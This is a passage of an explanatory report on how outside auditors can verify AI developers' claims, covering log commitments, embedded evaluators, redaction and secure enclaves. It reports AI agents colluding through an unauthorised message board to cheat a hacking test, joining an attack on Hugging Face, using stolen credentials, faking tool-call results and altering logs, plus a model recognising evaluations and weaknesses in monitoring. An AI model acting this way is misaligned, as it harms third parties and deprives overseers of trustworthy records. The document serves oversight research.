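Even if every answer in an audit is honest, the company can change the model the next day. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, ask how an auditor could choose her queries so that her estimate of the model's fairness would still hold after such a change. They assume that she knows what type of model the company uses and that the company won't contradict an answer it has already given. An audit is manipulation-proof if every model of that type consistent with the recorded answers has a fairness gap close to her estimate.

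For example, suppose a lender approves everyone whose credit score reaches a cutoff between 1 and 100. The auditor asks about a score of 50, then 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. After at most seven queries, only one cutoff fits the answers, and the lender can't change it without contradicting one of them. Seven random queries would usually leave several possible cutoffs.

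Random queries give an accurate estimate of the current gap but do little to stop the company from changing it later. In Yan and Zhang's example, the auditor queries half the people in a group, and the company then switches to a model that treats the other half differently. The gap can move by up to 50 percentage points while all the answers the auditor saw stay the same.

Carefully chosen queries help only when the model is simple. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if a platform's models can fit any data, no way of choosing queries beats random sampling. Their proof concerns yes-or-no classifiers, but a large language model is even more flexible, so an auditor shouldn't expect carefully chosen queries to constrain its developer. She can hold back some prompts until after the release, so that the developer can't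 prepare by fixing only the answers she has already seen.

### Committing to the log before the auditor chooses

The auditor's best protection against a doctored log is to make the developer fix its contents before it knows which records she will check. In the invented case, this could work as follows:

1. Before the test, the two sides agree on what counts as a record. The test software gives each run a number when it starts and numbers each record within the run.
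2. When the run ends, the developer computes a hash of every record, adding a random value to each so that nobody can guess a short record from its hash. It then hashes the whole list of hashes to get a single fingerprint.
3. That day, it sends the auditor the fingerprint, the number of records and a hash of the model's weights.
4. The auditor then picks 300 record numbers at random.
5. The developer hands over those 300 records with their random values and the list of hashes. The auditor recomputes the 300 hashes, checks them against the list, and checks the list against the fingerprint.
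6. She compares the content of the 300 records with evidence that the developer doesn't control, such as users' copies or her own rerun.

The developer discloses only 300 records, and the list of hashes for all 10,400 takes up about a third of a megabyte. The developer must provide the hashes before it learns the 300 numbers. Otherwise it could clean up those records and leave the rest, much as Meta did with the searches. Picking at random also protects the developer from an auditor who selects records to reach a conclusion she already favours.

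Suppose someone altered 1% of the records before the developer computed the hashes. Each random pick has a 99% chance of missing the altered ones, so the chance that 300 picks hit at least one is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The result depends heavily on how many records someone altered:

| Share of records altered | Chance that 300 random picks hit at least one | Picks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
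| 5% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.4% | 70% | 748 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

These figures assume a very large log, and an auditor needs somewhat fewer picks for a log of 10,400 records. To turn 130 harmful answers into the reported 40, the developer would have to alter 90 records, or 0.87% of the log. A sample of 300 picks would include at least one of them about 93% of the time. If the developer needed to hide only ten harmful answers, the same sample would miss all ten altered records about three times in four.

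An auditor may sample an altered record without recognising it, because the developer hashed it after the change, so its hash is valid. If her outside evidence exposes only half of the altered records she samples, her chance of detecting tampering with 1% of the records falls from 95% to 78%. A user's saved copy is much stronger evidence about a single record than rerunning the prompt, which is weak evidence because a chat model's answers vary from run to run.

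### Sequence numbers and outside records

Sequence numbers help expose deletions. If the log jumps from record 4,011 to 4,013, the auditor can ask what happened to 4,012. But a developer that deletes records and renumbers the rest leaves no gap. To prevent this, the software can include each record's hash in the next record, so that removing one breaks the chain. If the developer also sends the latest hash to the auditor every day, it could rewrite only the current day's records without detection.

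Numbering doesn't reveal tests that the developer ran outside the agreed software, but the auditor can look for them in records kept for other purposes, such as a cloud provider's bills or the developer's usage totals. Running a 10,000-prompt test five times uses roughly five times as much computing as running it once, so the extra runs may show up there.

An auditor can check the produced logs of real use against copies that users kept. Business customers often log their own API calls, and the music publishers suing Anthropic had their own record of the prompts they had sent. If a developer dropped 5% of conversations at random and 100 users each supplied one, the chance that at least one was missing from the produced log would be over 99%. If half the users were missing, as at Facebook, conversations from ten users would almost certainly be enough to reveal the gap.

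Volunteers aren't a random sample, though, so their copies may not reveal missing records from types of users who never volunteer. Users can also fake a copy, so the auditor should check the time and any identifying code in it before accusing the developer of deleting a record. Some records will be missing for lawful reasons, such as a user's request to delete them. The developer should list these deletions, with dates and reasons, when it sends the fingerprint.

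When the data are only totals, the auditor has to compare totals, as Giglietto did. The comparison should come before the analysis, because many of the researchers in 2021 had already published when they learned of the problem.

### Comparing the audited model with the deployed one

To check that customers get the model she tested, an auditor can buy ordinary access under a name the developer won't recognise and send some of the same prompts. For a yes-or-no classifier, one different answer shows that something has changed. For a chat model, she has to compare rates over many prompts. She should repeat the check after the release, because companies change their systems. Godinot and colleagues note in a 2026 paper that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation.

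Their protocol combines this comparison with commitment. The auditor and developer agree on, say, 2,000 queries. The developer answers them all and sends a cryptographic digest that fixes the answers. The auditor then collects 400 of them through private information retrieval, a technique for fetching an entry from a database without its owner learning which one. The 400 include a few "canaries", queries whose true answers the auditor already knows, for example from the public API. In the researchers' timings, a retrieval from a one-gigabyte database took about 0.12 seconds.

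By their formula, a developer could get a 95% chance of hiding the one-point gap by changing about 220 of the 2,000 answers, compared with two of 400 in an ordinary audit. With five canaries, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised, the auditor's chance of catching the developer would rise from 2% to 37%. But a developer willing to accept roughly even odds of failing to hide the gap would need to change only about ten answers, the same share as two in 400 and no easier to catch. The protocol also did poorly when one group was small. On a dataset of online posts in which the smaller group made up 8%, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 canaries.

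None of these checks can catch a model that behaves differently during a test. In that case the developer hasn't changed any answers, the hashes match, and the public gets the same weights. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 recognised an alignment evaluation in 52% of samples, which shows that the possibility is real but not that the model changed its answers as a result. Hiding which of 2,000 queries count doesn't help if the model can tell that all of them are test questions.

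The auditor can make her prompts harder to recognise as tests by basing them on real conversations and sending them through ordinary accounts, mixed with everyday requests. She can also grade a random sample of logged customer conversations and compare the rate of harmful answers with that on similar test prompts. A model that gives harmful answers to 0.4% of test prompts and 2% of similar customer requests fails the comparison, whatever the reason.

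### What a hash cannot show

A matching hash doesn't show that a log was accurate when it was hashed, since a developer can hash an invented log as easily as a real one. It also doesn't show that the log was the only one. A developer could hash the logs from five runs and later produce only the best one, so it has to send each hash before it knows which log it will want to use. Without an independent record of when the hash arrived, the developer could also have computed it the day before the audit.

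A mismatch can also be hard to interpret. If the developer re-saves a log in a different format, the hash changes even though every answer stays the same. The hash doesn't show whether one comma or a thousand scores changed, so the auditor needs both versions to find out.

A hash of the weights identifies a model snapshot, but it doesn't show which snapshot produced a given log or a live answer to a customer. The auditor can get reasonable evidence about the log by rerunning some of its prompts on the hashed weights. For live answers, she has to rely on comparisons like those above, unless the developer can supply a cryptographic proof that the hashed weights produced them.

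## What can auditors establish when they work inside the developer's premises?

An auditor who works in the developer's offices can look for logs that nobody sent her. In the invented case, she could open the database of test results, list every run of the 10,000 prompts, and ask the engineer who started them why there were five runs. She doesn't need to know in advance which files or fields to request. Many litigants failed to get metadata because they didn't know what to request.

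In return for granting access, the developer controls the room, the devices and what leaves the building. The auditor often works on a company laptop with an escort nearby, and the company reads her report before the public does. Experts who inspect source code for US courts work under similar restrictions, but a judge can change those terms if they prove unworkable, while an embedded auditor can rely only on her contract.

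Anthropic prefers a comparison with banking. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company argues that regulators place examiners inside large banks because a large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners.

### Three arrangements at OpenAI

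OpenAI let outsiders in on three different sets of terms in 2026:

| | Hugging Face inquiry | Monitoring pilot | November agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What OpenAI's agents did, mostly from 7 to 13 July; seven agreed questions | Weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, with a separate task for each assessor |
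| People and time | Three researchers, six days | Two researchers, 21 July to 11 August | Apollo has six people for four months |
| Materials | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, but not the main model | Internal code and documentation, on OpenAI's devices | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, depending on the assessor |
| Staff contact | Conversations that OpenAI arranged | Some technical staff | Approved staff for Apollo and Transluce; Apollo can ask for others |
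| Redaction | The report notes any cuts that matter to its conclusions | OpenAI can redact the public summary, and the evaluators can't disclose the cuts | Apollo can explain how cuts affect its conclusions |

The inquiry took at most 18 person-days and the pilot about 32. Apollo's team will have roughly 500 if all six people work full time.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let three researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

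OpenAI first gave the researchers two days on its premises, then invited them back twice because the earlier data had limitations. These details come from the full report, which readers quote in the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation*. The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI covered AI usage worth about $400,000 at its public prices.

The transcripts were good evidence of what the agents did and what reasons they gave. The reason they gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. But the investigators couldn't query the model behind roughly 95% of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't test an agent's stated reasons by changing one instruction and running the model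 again to see whether it still joined the attack.

A few weeks earlier, METR had argued that investigators should ask which "motives" drove such behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Finding out how the motives arose would probably require both the model and its training records. Locking away a model that had led an attack was sensible, but OpenAI could perhaps have let the investigators query a copy on machines with no outside connection.

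The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI drew on the inquiry for a separate report, which the three researchers didn't see before publication, so readers can't assume that the researchers confirmed its contents.

Time limited the inquiry as much as scope did. Even if all three researchers had spent all six days reading, each would have had to get through about 72 transcripts a day. They delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, whose results Greenblatt described as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. The researchers mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself responsible for about 5% of the activity under investigation. One agent under investigation had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change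 to a private Hugging Face project, with a misleading description. The AI analysing the transcript didn't make clear that this was malicious, though the researchers found no specific evidence that it had understated the matter on purpose.

An auditor in this position should read a random sample of transcripts herself and compare them with the AI's accounts. If she checks 60 and finds no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 5%, or 65 of the 1,300. She should also use a model from another developer if the company allows it on its machines.

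The inquiry also found false records that a hash can't expose. In more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, an agent had deliberately made a tool call appear to return something it hadn't. The fakes the researchers saw were easy-to-notice tests. Agents also altered some activity logs, though not the ones used to produce the transcripts. The software accurately recorded what the agent gave it, so the auditor needs to compare the transcript with records the agent can't reach, such as the network traffic from its sandbox. That is easier on the developer's premises, where she can ask for both. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

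### Three weeks with the monitoring system

During the pilot, METR and Redwood each had one researcher at OpenAI. According to a Reuters report published by the Singapore news site CNA, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They were escorted on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it has since patched all those that affected its production safeguards.

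METR and Redwood haven't verified the patches, so the public has the word of two outside researchers that the system had weaknesses, but only OpenAI's word that it has fixed them. A short return visit to repeat the successful attacks would have provided much better evidence that the patches work, though it couldn't have shown that no other weaknesses remained.

OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. Much of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a weakness could help someone exploit it. The ban on disclosing redactions is harder to justify, because knowing that OpenAI had removed a passage about the severity of one finding would help an attacker very little. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

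The pilot's results were also out of date by the time the public saw them. The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it, and the summary came out on 22 October.

### The four assessors of November

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and ITPro quotes it as saying that they support its commitments under the White House Accord. The tasks are:

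- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards). It also has a preliminary agreement for another test of the monitoring system.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after training.
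- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training.

The assessors have different degrees of freedom. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access, and can sample saved versions of the model, its recorded attempts at tasks and the monitoring records. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, and relays a report that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion.

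Apollo has the most clearly stated claims under test, which Mowshowitz lists:

1. Nothing in training rewarded models for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers.
2. Models don't resort to it even in demanding tests that try to provoke it.
3. No model has tried it while in use inside OpenAI.
4. If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Apollo can refute any of these claims with one good counterexample, but confirming them is much harder. To test the claim about training, it will get training data, records of interventions in training, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviours, and the tools and computing power to run its own experiments. These materials are good for the purpose because Apollo can look for rewards that encouraged bad behaviour and then test how the model responds.

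Testing the claim about internal use requires a different sample. If OpenAI's monitors flag 50 suspicious sessions out of a million, Apollo can read all 50 and find them harmless, but the sessions that matter most may be among the 999,950 that the monitors passed. If Apollo reads 3,000 of those at random and finds no attempt at subversion, the true rate could still be about one in a thousand, or 1,000 sessions. A better test would plant some attempts, count how many the monitors catch, and use that figure to judge how much to trust a clean record.

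### Publishing what employees say

Apollo's terms set out what happens when an assessor learns something in conversation. She can publish it only if OpenAI provides a formal attestation or she can establish it independently. In the invented case, suppose an engineer tells her that the company ran the test five times:

1. She searches the run logs. If she finds all five runs, she can report them as her own finding, subject to redaction.
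2. If the logs no longer exist, she asks the company to attest to the five runs. If it does, she can publish the statement and the company has to answer for it.
3. If the company declines, she can say so and explain how the refusal limits her conclusions, but she can't publish what the engineer told her.

Auditors have some good reasons to look for independent evidence of what an engineer tells them. The engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, and an auditor shouldn't accuse a company based on one conversation. Looking for that evidence also turns a remark into something the auditor can test.

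The rule's weakness is that the company decides whether the public hears a true statement that left no record. Asking the company for an attestation also reveals what one of its employees has been saying, and the company may easily guess who it was if only a few people have permission to talk.

Apollo's staff can't talk freely to everyone in the building either. OpenAI draws up a list of approved employees. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. This would discourage employees from reporting something that managers were hiding. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list.

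OpenAI can also withhold material on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones. Apollo's main protection is its right to describe what it couldn't assess. It will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will include its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

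### Anthropic's pledge and METR's proposal

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September to bring in embedded evaluators. *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, published by ITPro, reports that the company named Accenture's Faculty as its first and promised access "comparable to an employee's", but said the details were "still being worked out".

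By 15 October, Anthropic had a much more specific arrangement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can publicly object to redactions it considers excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

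Not every evaluator at Anthropic gets these terms. SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers, which allows narrow investigations and requires Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. METR is in the highest tier. Anthropic says its other partnerships are at an early stage, and that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review.

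METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Without customer data, METR could check the 0.4% claim against the original test and every rerun, but couldn't compare the result with how the model answers real customers. Anthropic could narrow this gap without showing METR the conversations, for example by letting METR write a marking program that Anthropic's staff run on a random sample of them. METR would then have to trust the staff to choose the sample and run the program properly.

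The restriction on architectural details matters less for claims about a model's answers, but it could matter a lot for claims that outsiders can follow its reasoning, because the architecture partly determines how much of that reasoning appears as text. Anthropic fears leaks because METR's staff may also work with other developers. It says it generally tries to share architectural details after an internal review when the stakes justify it.

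METR proposed its own terms on 14 October, under which developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and be open about redactions and limits on access. In an October proposal for assessing alignment, it also wrote that evaluators should "ideally have codebase and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee studying similar questions" would have, including access to the training code and the company's simulation tools.

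This definition is useful because it compares the assessor with a particular employee. "Employee-like access" alone is vague, since an accountant and a researcher at the same company can open very different files. The comparison also gives the assessor grounds to complain. If a researcher on the alignment team can search all the training runs and the assessor can't, the assessor has less access than the contract promised.

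### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

In September, Sam Altman said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Critics think the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx called their scope narrow and points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Someone who wanted to know why a team ignored a warning would probably look there first.

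OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The magazine also criticises OpenAI for approving, in many cases, each member of the assessors' teams.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set a standard for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and to share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

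Both accounts can be accurate. Apollo has much deeper access to training data and unreleased models than most outside evaluators have had, but less than an employee has. The lack of an industry standard is a fair reason to start small, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September. Anthropic's terms with METR also make it harder to argue that broader access is impractical, although the arrangement is new and the description of its terms comes from Anthropic.

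The dismissal of three OpenAI employees who worked on safety has added to the distrust. All three later said they were worried the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back" an "awkward overpromise". Boise State Public Radio's account includes OpenAI's defence of the assessment programme but no explanation from the company for the dismissals. The account doesn't show that the three were dismissed for their views on embedded evaluators. The dismissals may still make some of the remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor.

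### Fear of leaks and dependence on access

Developers have some reason to fear leaks to rivals. Many evaluators work for several laboratories, and even an honest evaluator may find it hard to forget a training trick she learned at a previous one. A contract can forbid her to disclose it, but the developer may never find out if she does.

Evaluators can reduce this risk through their own security. METR lets researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorised to access, and restricts most of its services to approved devices, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. These measures don't remove the risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes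 they reached no sensitive information.

Keeping all the evidence on the developer's machines protects against both kinds of leak, but it also means the assessor can't go back to it if someone disputes her report a year later. A contract could require the developer to preserve a sealed copy of everything she relied on, give her a hash of it, and let her or a successor return to examine it.

The assessor may also hesitate to publish criticism if the developer can refuse to invite her again. One LessWrong reader argued that the Hugging Face report wasn't independent for this reason, and wanted investigators with the powers of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, so saying it wasn't independent goes too far. But the concern about future access is sound, and refusing payment doesn't solve it.

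Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no stake in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Its partnership with Accenture is slightly at odds with this principle, because the two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. METR looks less dependent, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, but Anthropic and OpenAI still decide which evaluators to admit.

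### Using the AI Assurance Levels as a yardstick

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for audits, from AAL-1, where the auditor takes the most on trust, to AAL-4, where she assumes that the company may be deceiving her. Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels instead measure what an evaluator can do with a model. An auditor could have access to every activation and gradient and still rely on the company's word that it ran a test only once.

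The Hugging Face inquiry was shorter than the several weeks or months that Brundage and colleagues expect even at AAL-1, though the scale is an imperfect fit for an investigation of one incident. The pilot lasted about long enough for AAL-1, and its evaluators also had to accept a company statement about the patches, which were an important point. METR's position at Anthropic is probably closer to AAL-2, because its team can look for internal evidence to check what staff tell them.

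None of these arrangements is close to AAL-4. An auditor who suspects deception can't rely on a laptop the developer configured or a list of interviewees the developer wrote. She would need test environments that the developer can't monitor and records from people outside the company. Most claims don't require these measures. A developer that has made an honest counting mistake won't have tampered with her laptop, and an assessor at AAL-1 could well find the mistake.

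### What can a reader verify in a redacted report?

The public sees only what is left after redaction. Suppose the assessor in the invented case reads all 10,400 answers and finds 130 harmful ones. She also learns that the company ran the test five times and published the run with the lowest rate. What a reader can conclude depends on which detail the company removes:

| Redacted detail | What the reader can still work out | What the reader can't tell |
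|---|---|---|
| The prompts | The rate, which is 130 out of 10,400 or 1.25% | Whether the prompts were a fair test |
| The total number of answers | That the model gave 130 harmful answers | Whether the published 0.4% was wrong |
| The number of runs | The rate in the published run | Whether the company picked its best run |
| The model snapshot | The rate for some version of the model | Whether customers use that version |

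Removing the prompts does the least damage, although they are often the most sensitive item in the table. The counts would rarely help a rival or an attacker, but readers can't check the arithmetic without them. Assessors should therefore try to get counts, dates and model versions exempted from redaction before they start work, when the company doesn't yet know whether the numbers will embarrass it.

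In every row, the reader has to trust that the assessor counted correctly. She can only look for indirect support, for instance by sending her own prompts to the public model or comparing reports from assessors who worked separately.

Readers also need to know how much control the company had over the text. OpenAI had to approve METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) and, later, the post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which non-public information could appear in the public report. A company with that power could, in principle, remove a fact that contradicts its claim, and readers would not be able to tell that anything was missing.

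The Hugging Face report handled redaction better. It opens with a statement, reproduced in beSpacific's repost of *Brief independent investigation* (2026), that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The statement comes from people who saw the full version, so a reader who trusts them learns that the missing passages don't change the result. She still can't check the result, and the statement doesn't cover records that OpenAI never showed the researchers, such as those from before 7 July.

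## Can secure hardware or cryptographic proofs replace disclosure?

A reader of a redacted report has to trust the assessor, who relies on machines that the developer set up. Three techniques are meant to reduce that dependence by giving an auditor an answer computed from a log or model that she never sees. In remote analysis, she sends a program and the developer runs it on private data. With a secure enclave, her test runs on the developer's weights inside isolated hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the model on its own machines and proves the result.

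### Remote analysis

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, makes a tool called PySyft for this kind of work. An auditor could use it to check the 0.4% claim as follows:

1. The developer loads the test log onto a server that it controls. It gives the auditor a mock log, which has the same fields but invented contents.
2. The auditor writes a program that counts the samples, the errors and the harmful marks, and tries it on the mock log.
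3. The developer's staff read the program and her explanation of it, and decide whether to allow it.
4. The server runs the program on the real log, and the auditor receives only the counts, such as 10,400 samples, 400 errors and 40 harmful marks.

If none of the samples in the mock log ended in an error, she may not think to count errors, and a program written for completed samples could skip the 400 failures without warning. She should ask for a mock log that includes every status the test software can record.

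In 2023, OpenMined tried this approach with Dailymotion, a French video platform, as part of a project by the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups that works against extremist content online. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how outside researchers tested whether Dailymotion's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. The data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The researchers wrote their code on mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed it and ran it on the real data. The results showed no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos. Because the researchers never saw the real data, the company could skip an extensive legal review.

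The researchers still had to trust Dailymotion to put complete data on the server. Beers and Toner mention safeguards against deleted logs and swapped models only as possible additions to future versions. An error like Facebook's missing users could therefore have gone unnoticed.

Owners could also refuse any question in OpenMined's trials. Beers and Toner want legislation as a backstop, and cite a proposed US law that would require social media companies to give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. The EU already has a legal backstop for platform data.

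Remote analysis works better for counting than for judging. In the invented case, the auditor reread 1,000 answers and found six harmful ones that the developer had marked safe. A counting program would have missed them. She could send a second AI model to mark the answers again, but she couldn't tell how often it was wrong without reading some of the answers herself.

### Differential privacy

Even a total can reveal information about one person. Suppose an auditor asks how many users received a harmful answer and gets 130, then asks the same question excluding one particular user and gets 129. She knows that this user received a harmful answer. As Tlaie and Farrell note, safeguards have to limit what an outsider can learn from an evaluation as well as who has access.

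Differential privacy does this by adding random noise to each result, so that including or excluding any one person hardly changes the odds of any particular answer. For every possible result, it guarantees that:

Pr(result with the person's data) ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr(result without it)

The same limit applies with the two sides swapped. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy. At *ε* = 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%.

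For a count of users, the standard method (Laplace noise) keeps the reported number within about 3/*ε* of the true one 95% of the time. At *ε* = 0.1, the margin is ±30, so an auditor could still tell 130 harmed users from 40. At *ε* = 0.01, it is ±300, and she could not reliably tell them apart. The noise is the same size whether the true count is 40 or 40,000, so it distorts counts of rare harms the most.

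Privacy loss also accumulates across questions. Twenty questions at *ε* = 0.1 add up to a total loss of 2, which allows the odds to change by a factor of up to about 7.4. The developer therefore sets a total budget, and the auditor has to decide which questions to use it on.

Differential privacy protects the people in the data, so it would be sensible for logs of real conversations. A test log usually has nobody to protect, so the noise that differential privacy adds would make the audit less accurate for no benefit. It also doesn't hide the overall rate, which may be what the developer most wants to keep secret. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) suggests that other limits on outputs could stop outsiders from reconstructing a model from their test results.

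### Secure enclaves

An auditor who wants to run her own secret prompts can't rely on a server that the developer can read. A secure enclave can hide the prompts from the developer and the weights from the auditor. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a protocol that would work like this for a 10,000-prompt test:

1. Both sides agree on the software that the enclave will load. They publish it, so anyone can rebuild it and compute its hash.
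2. The enclave starts and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a hardware attestation, which lists hashes of the loaded software and includes the public half of that key. It signs with a secret key that nobody can extract from it.
3. The developer checks the attestation and encrypts its weights so that only this enclave can read them. The auditor does the same with her 10,000 prompts and her marking program.
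4. The enclave runs the test and produces one result, such as 125 harmful answers.
5. The chip signs a second statement, which ties the result to the hashes of the weights, the prompts and the marking program. The statement goes into a public log.
6. The developer can then serve customers from an enclave that loads only weights with the same hash and signs each answer.

The last step would let customers check that they are using the tested model, which is much stronger evidence than comparing rates of harmful answers. But the developer would have to run its commercial service in enclaves, because a result from a single test enclave proves nothing about the model customers use.

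According to Beers and Toner, OpenMined, Anthropic and the British government's AI institute tried an enclave evaluation. Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the test questions, and the institute couldn't see the model's weights. Once the weights and questions were in the enclave, the evaluation took less than two hours. The trial didn't involve real secrets, because the model was GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI had published in 2019, and the biology questions were also public.

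Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. That conclusion is fair for a question like Dailymotion's, but it was premature for the weights of a frontier model, since Beers and Toner expected scaling up to take significant engineering work.

#### Size, speed and price

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, in an enclave from Amazon's cloud service. They compressed the weights to 4 bits each to fit them into memory, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compared the results with the same compressed model on an ordinary processor and an uncompressed copy on a GPU:

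| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor.

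Even so, the 10,000 answers in the invented case, at 300 tokens each, would cost only about $174 in the enclave and $3.60 on the GPU, so money would hardly be an obstacle. One enclave would need 19 days, but several could share the work. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about fivefold with GPUs that support enclaves, such as Nvidia's H100.

Model size was a bigger problem. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that enclaves couldn't span several GPUs, and the largest models don't fit on one. Their protocol lets a developer compress a large model inside an enclave, which signs a statement that the small version came from the large one. The auditor then tests only the small version. The toxicity figures correspond to 12 and 13 answers out of 500, far too few to show whether compression affects the rate of harmful answers. For the 0.4% claim, the auditor should insist on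 the full model or test both versions on many more prompts.

#### Attacks on enclaves

With an enclave, an auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and, in this protocol, the cloud company, instead of the developer. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks that infer secrets from side effects of the computation, disrupt the protected program with malicious interrupts, or trick the hardware into treating two memory addresses as the same place. Because an attestation identifies the software and firmware, the auditor can reject any attestation from a version with a known weakness. But she can't easily repair an audit that relied on that version before the weakness was known.

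Nvidia's security promises for the H100 don't cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. A developer that hosts the enclave in its own data centre has the physical access and time to attempt one, and possibly a motive to forge a result. It would be safer to keep the machine in a building that neither the developer nor the auditor controls. They could also repeat the audit on different manufacturers' hardware, which would make a forged result harder to pass off, but a break in any one enclave could expose the weights.

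Developers have their own reasons to improve secure hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents research on using it to protect the company's model weights and its users' data. If a developer has already built an enclave for customers, offering it to auditors would cost less than building a new one.

An enclave can't correct a badly designed test. If the marking program counts only completed answers, the chip will sign the same misleading 0.4%. The auditor could make the program report every error and list the prompts that caused it, but more detailed output can also leak more information. The developer will therefore want to read her code, and she may have to negotiate each follow-up question.

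### Zero-knowledge proofs

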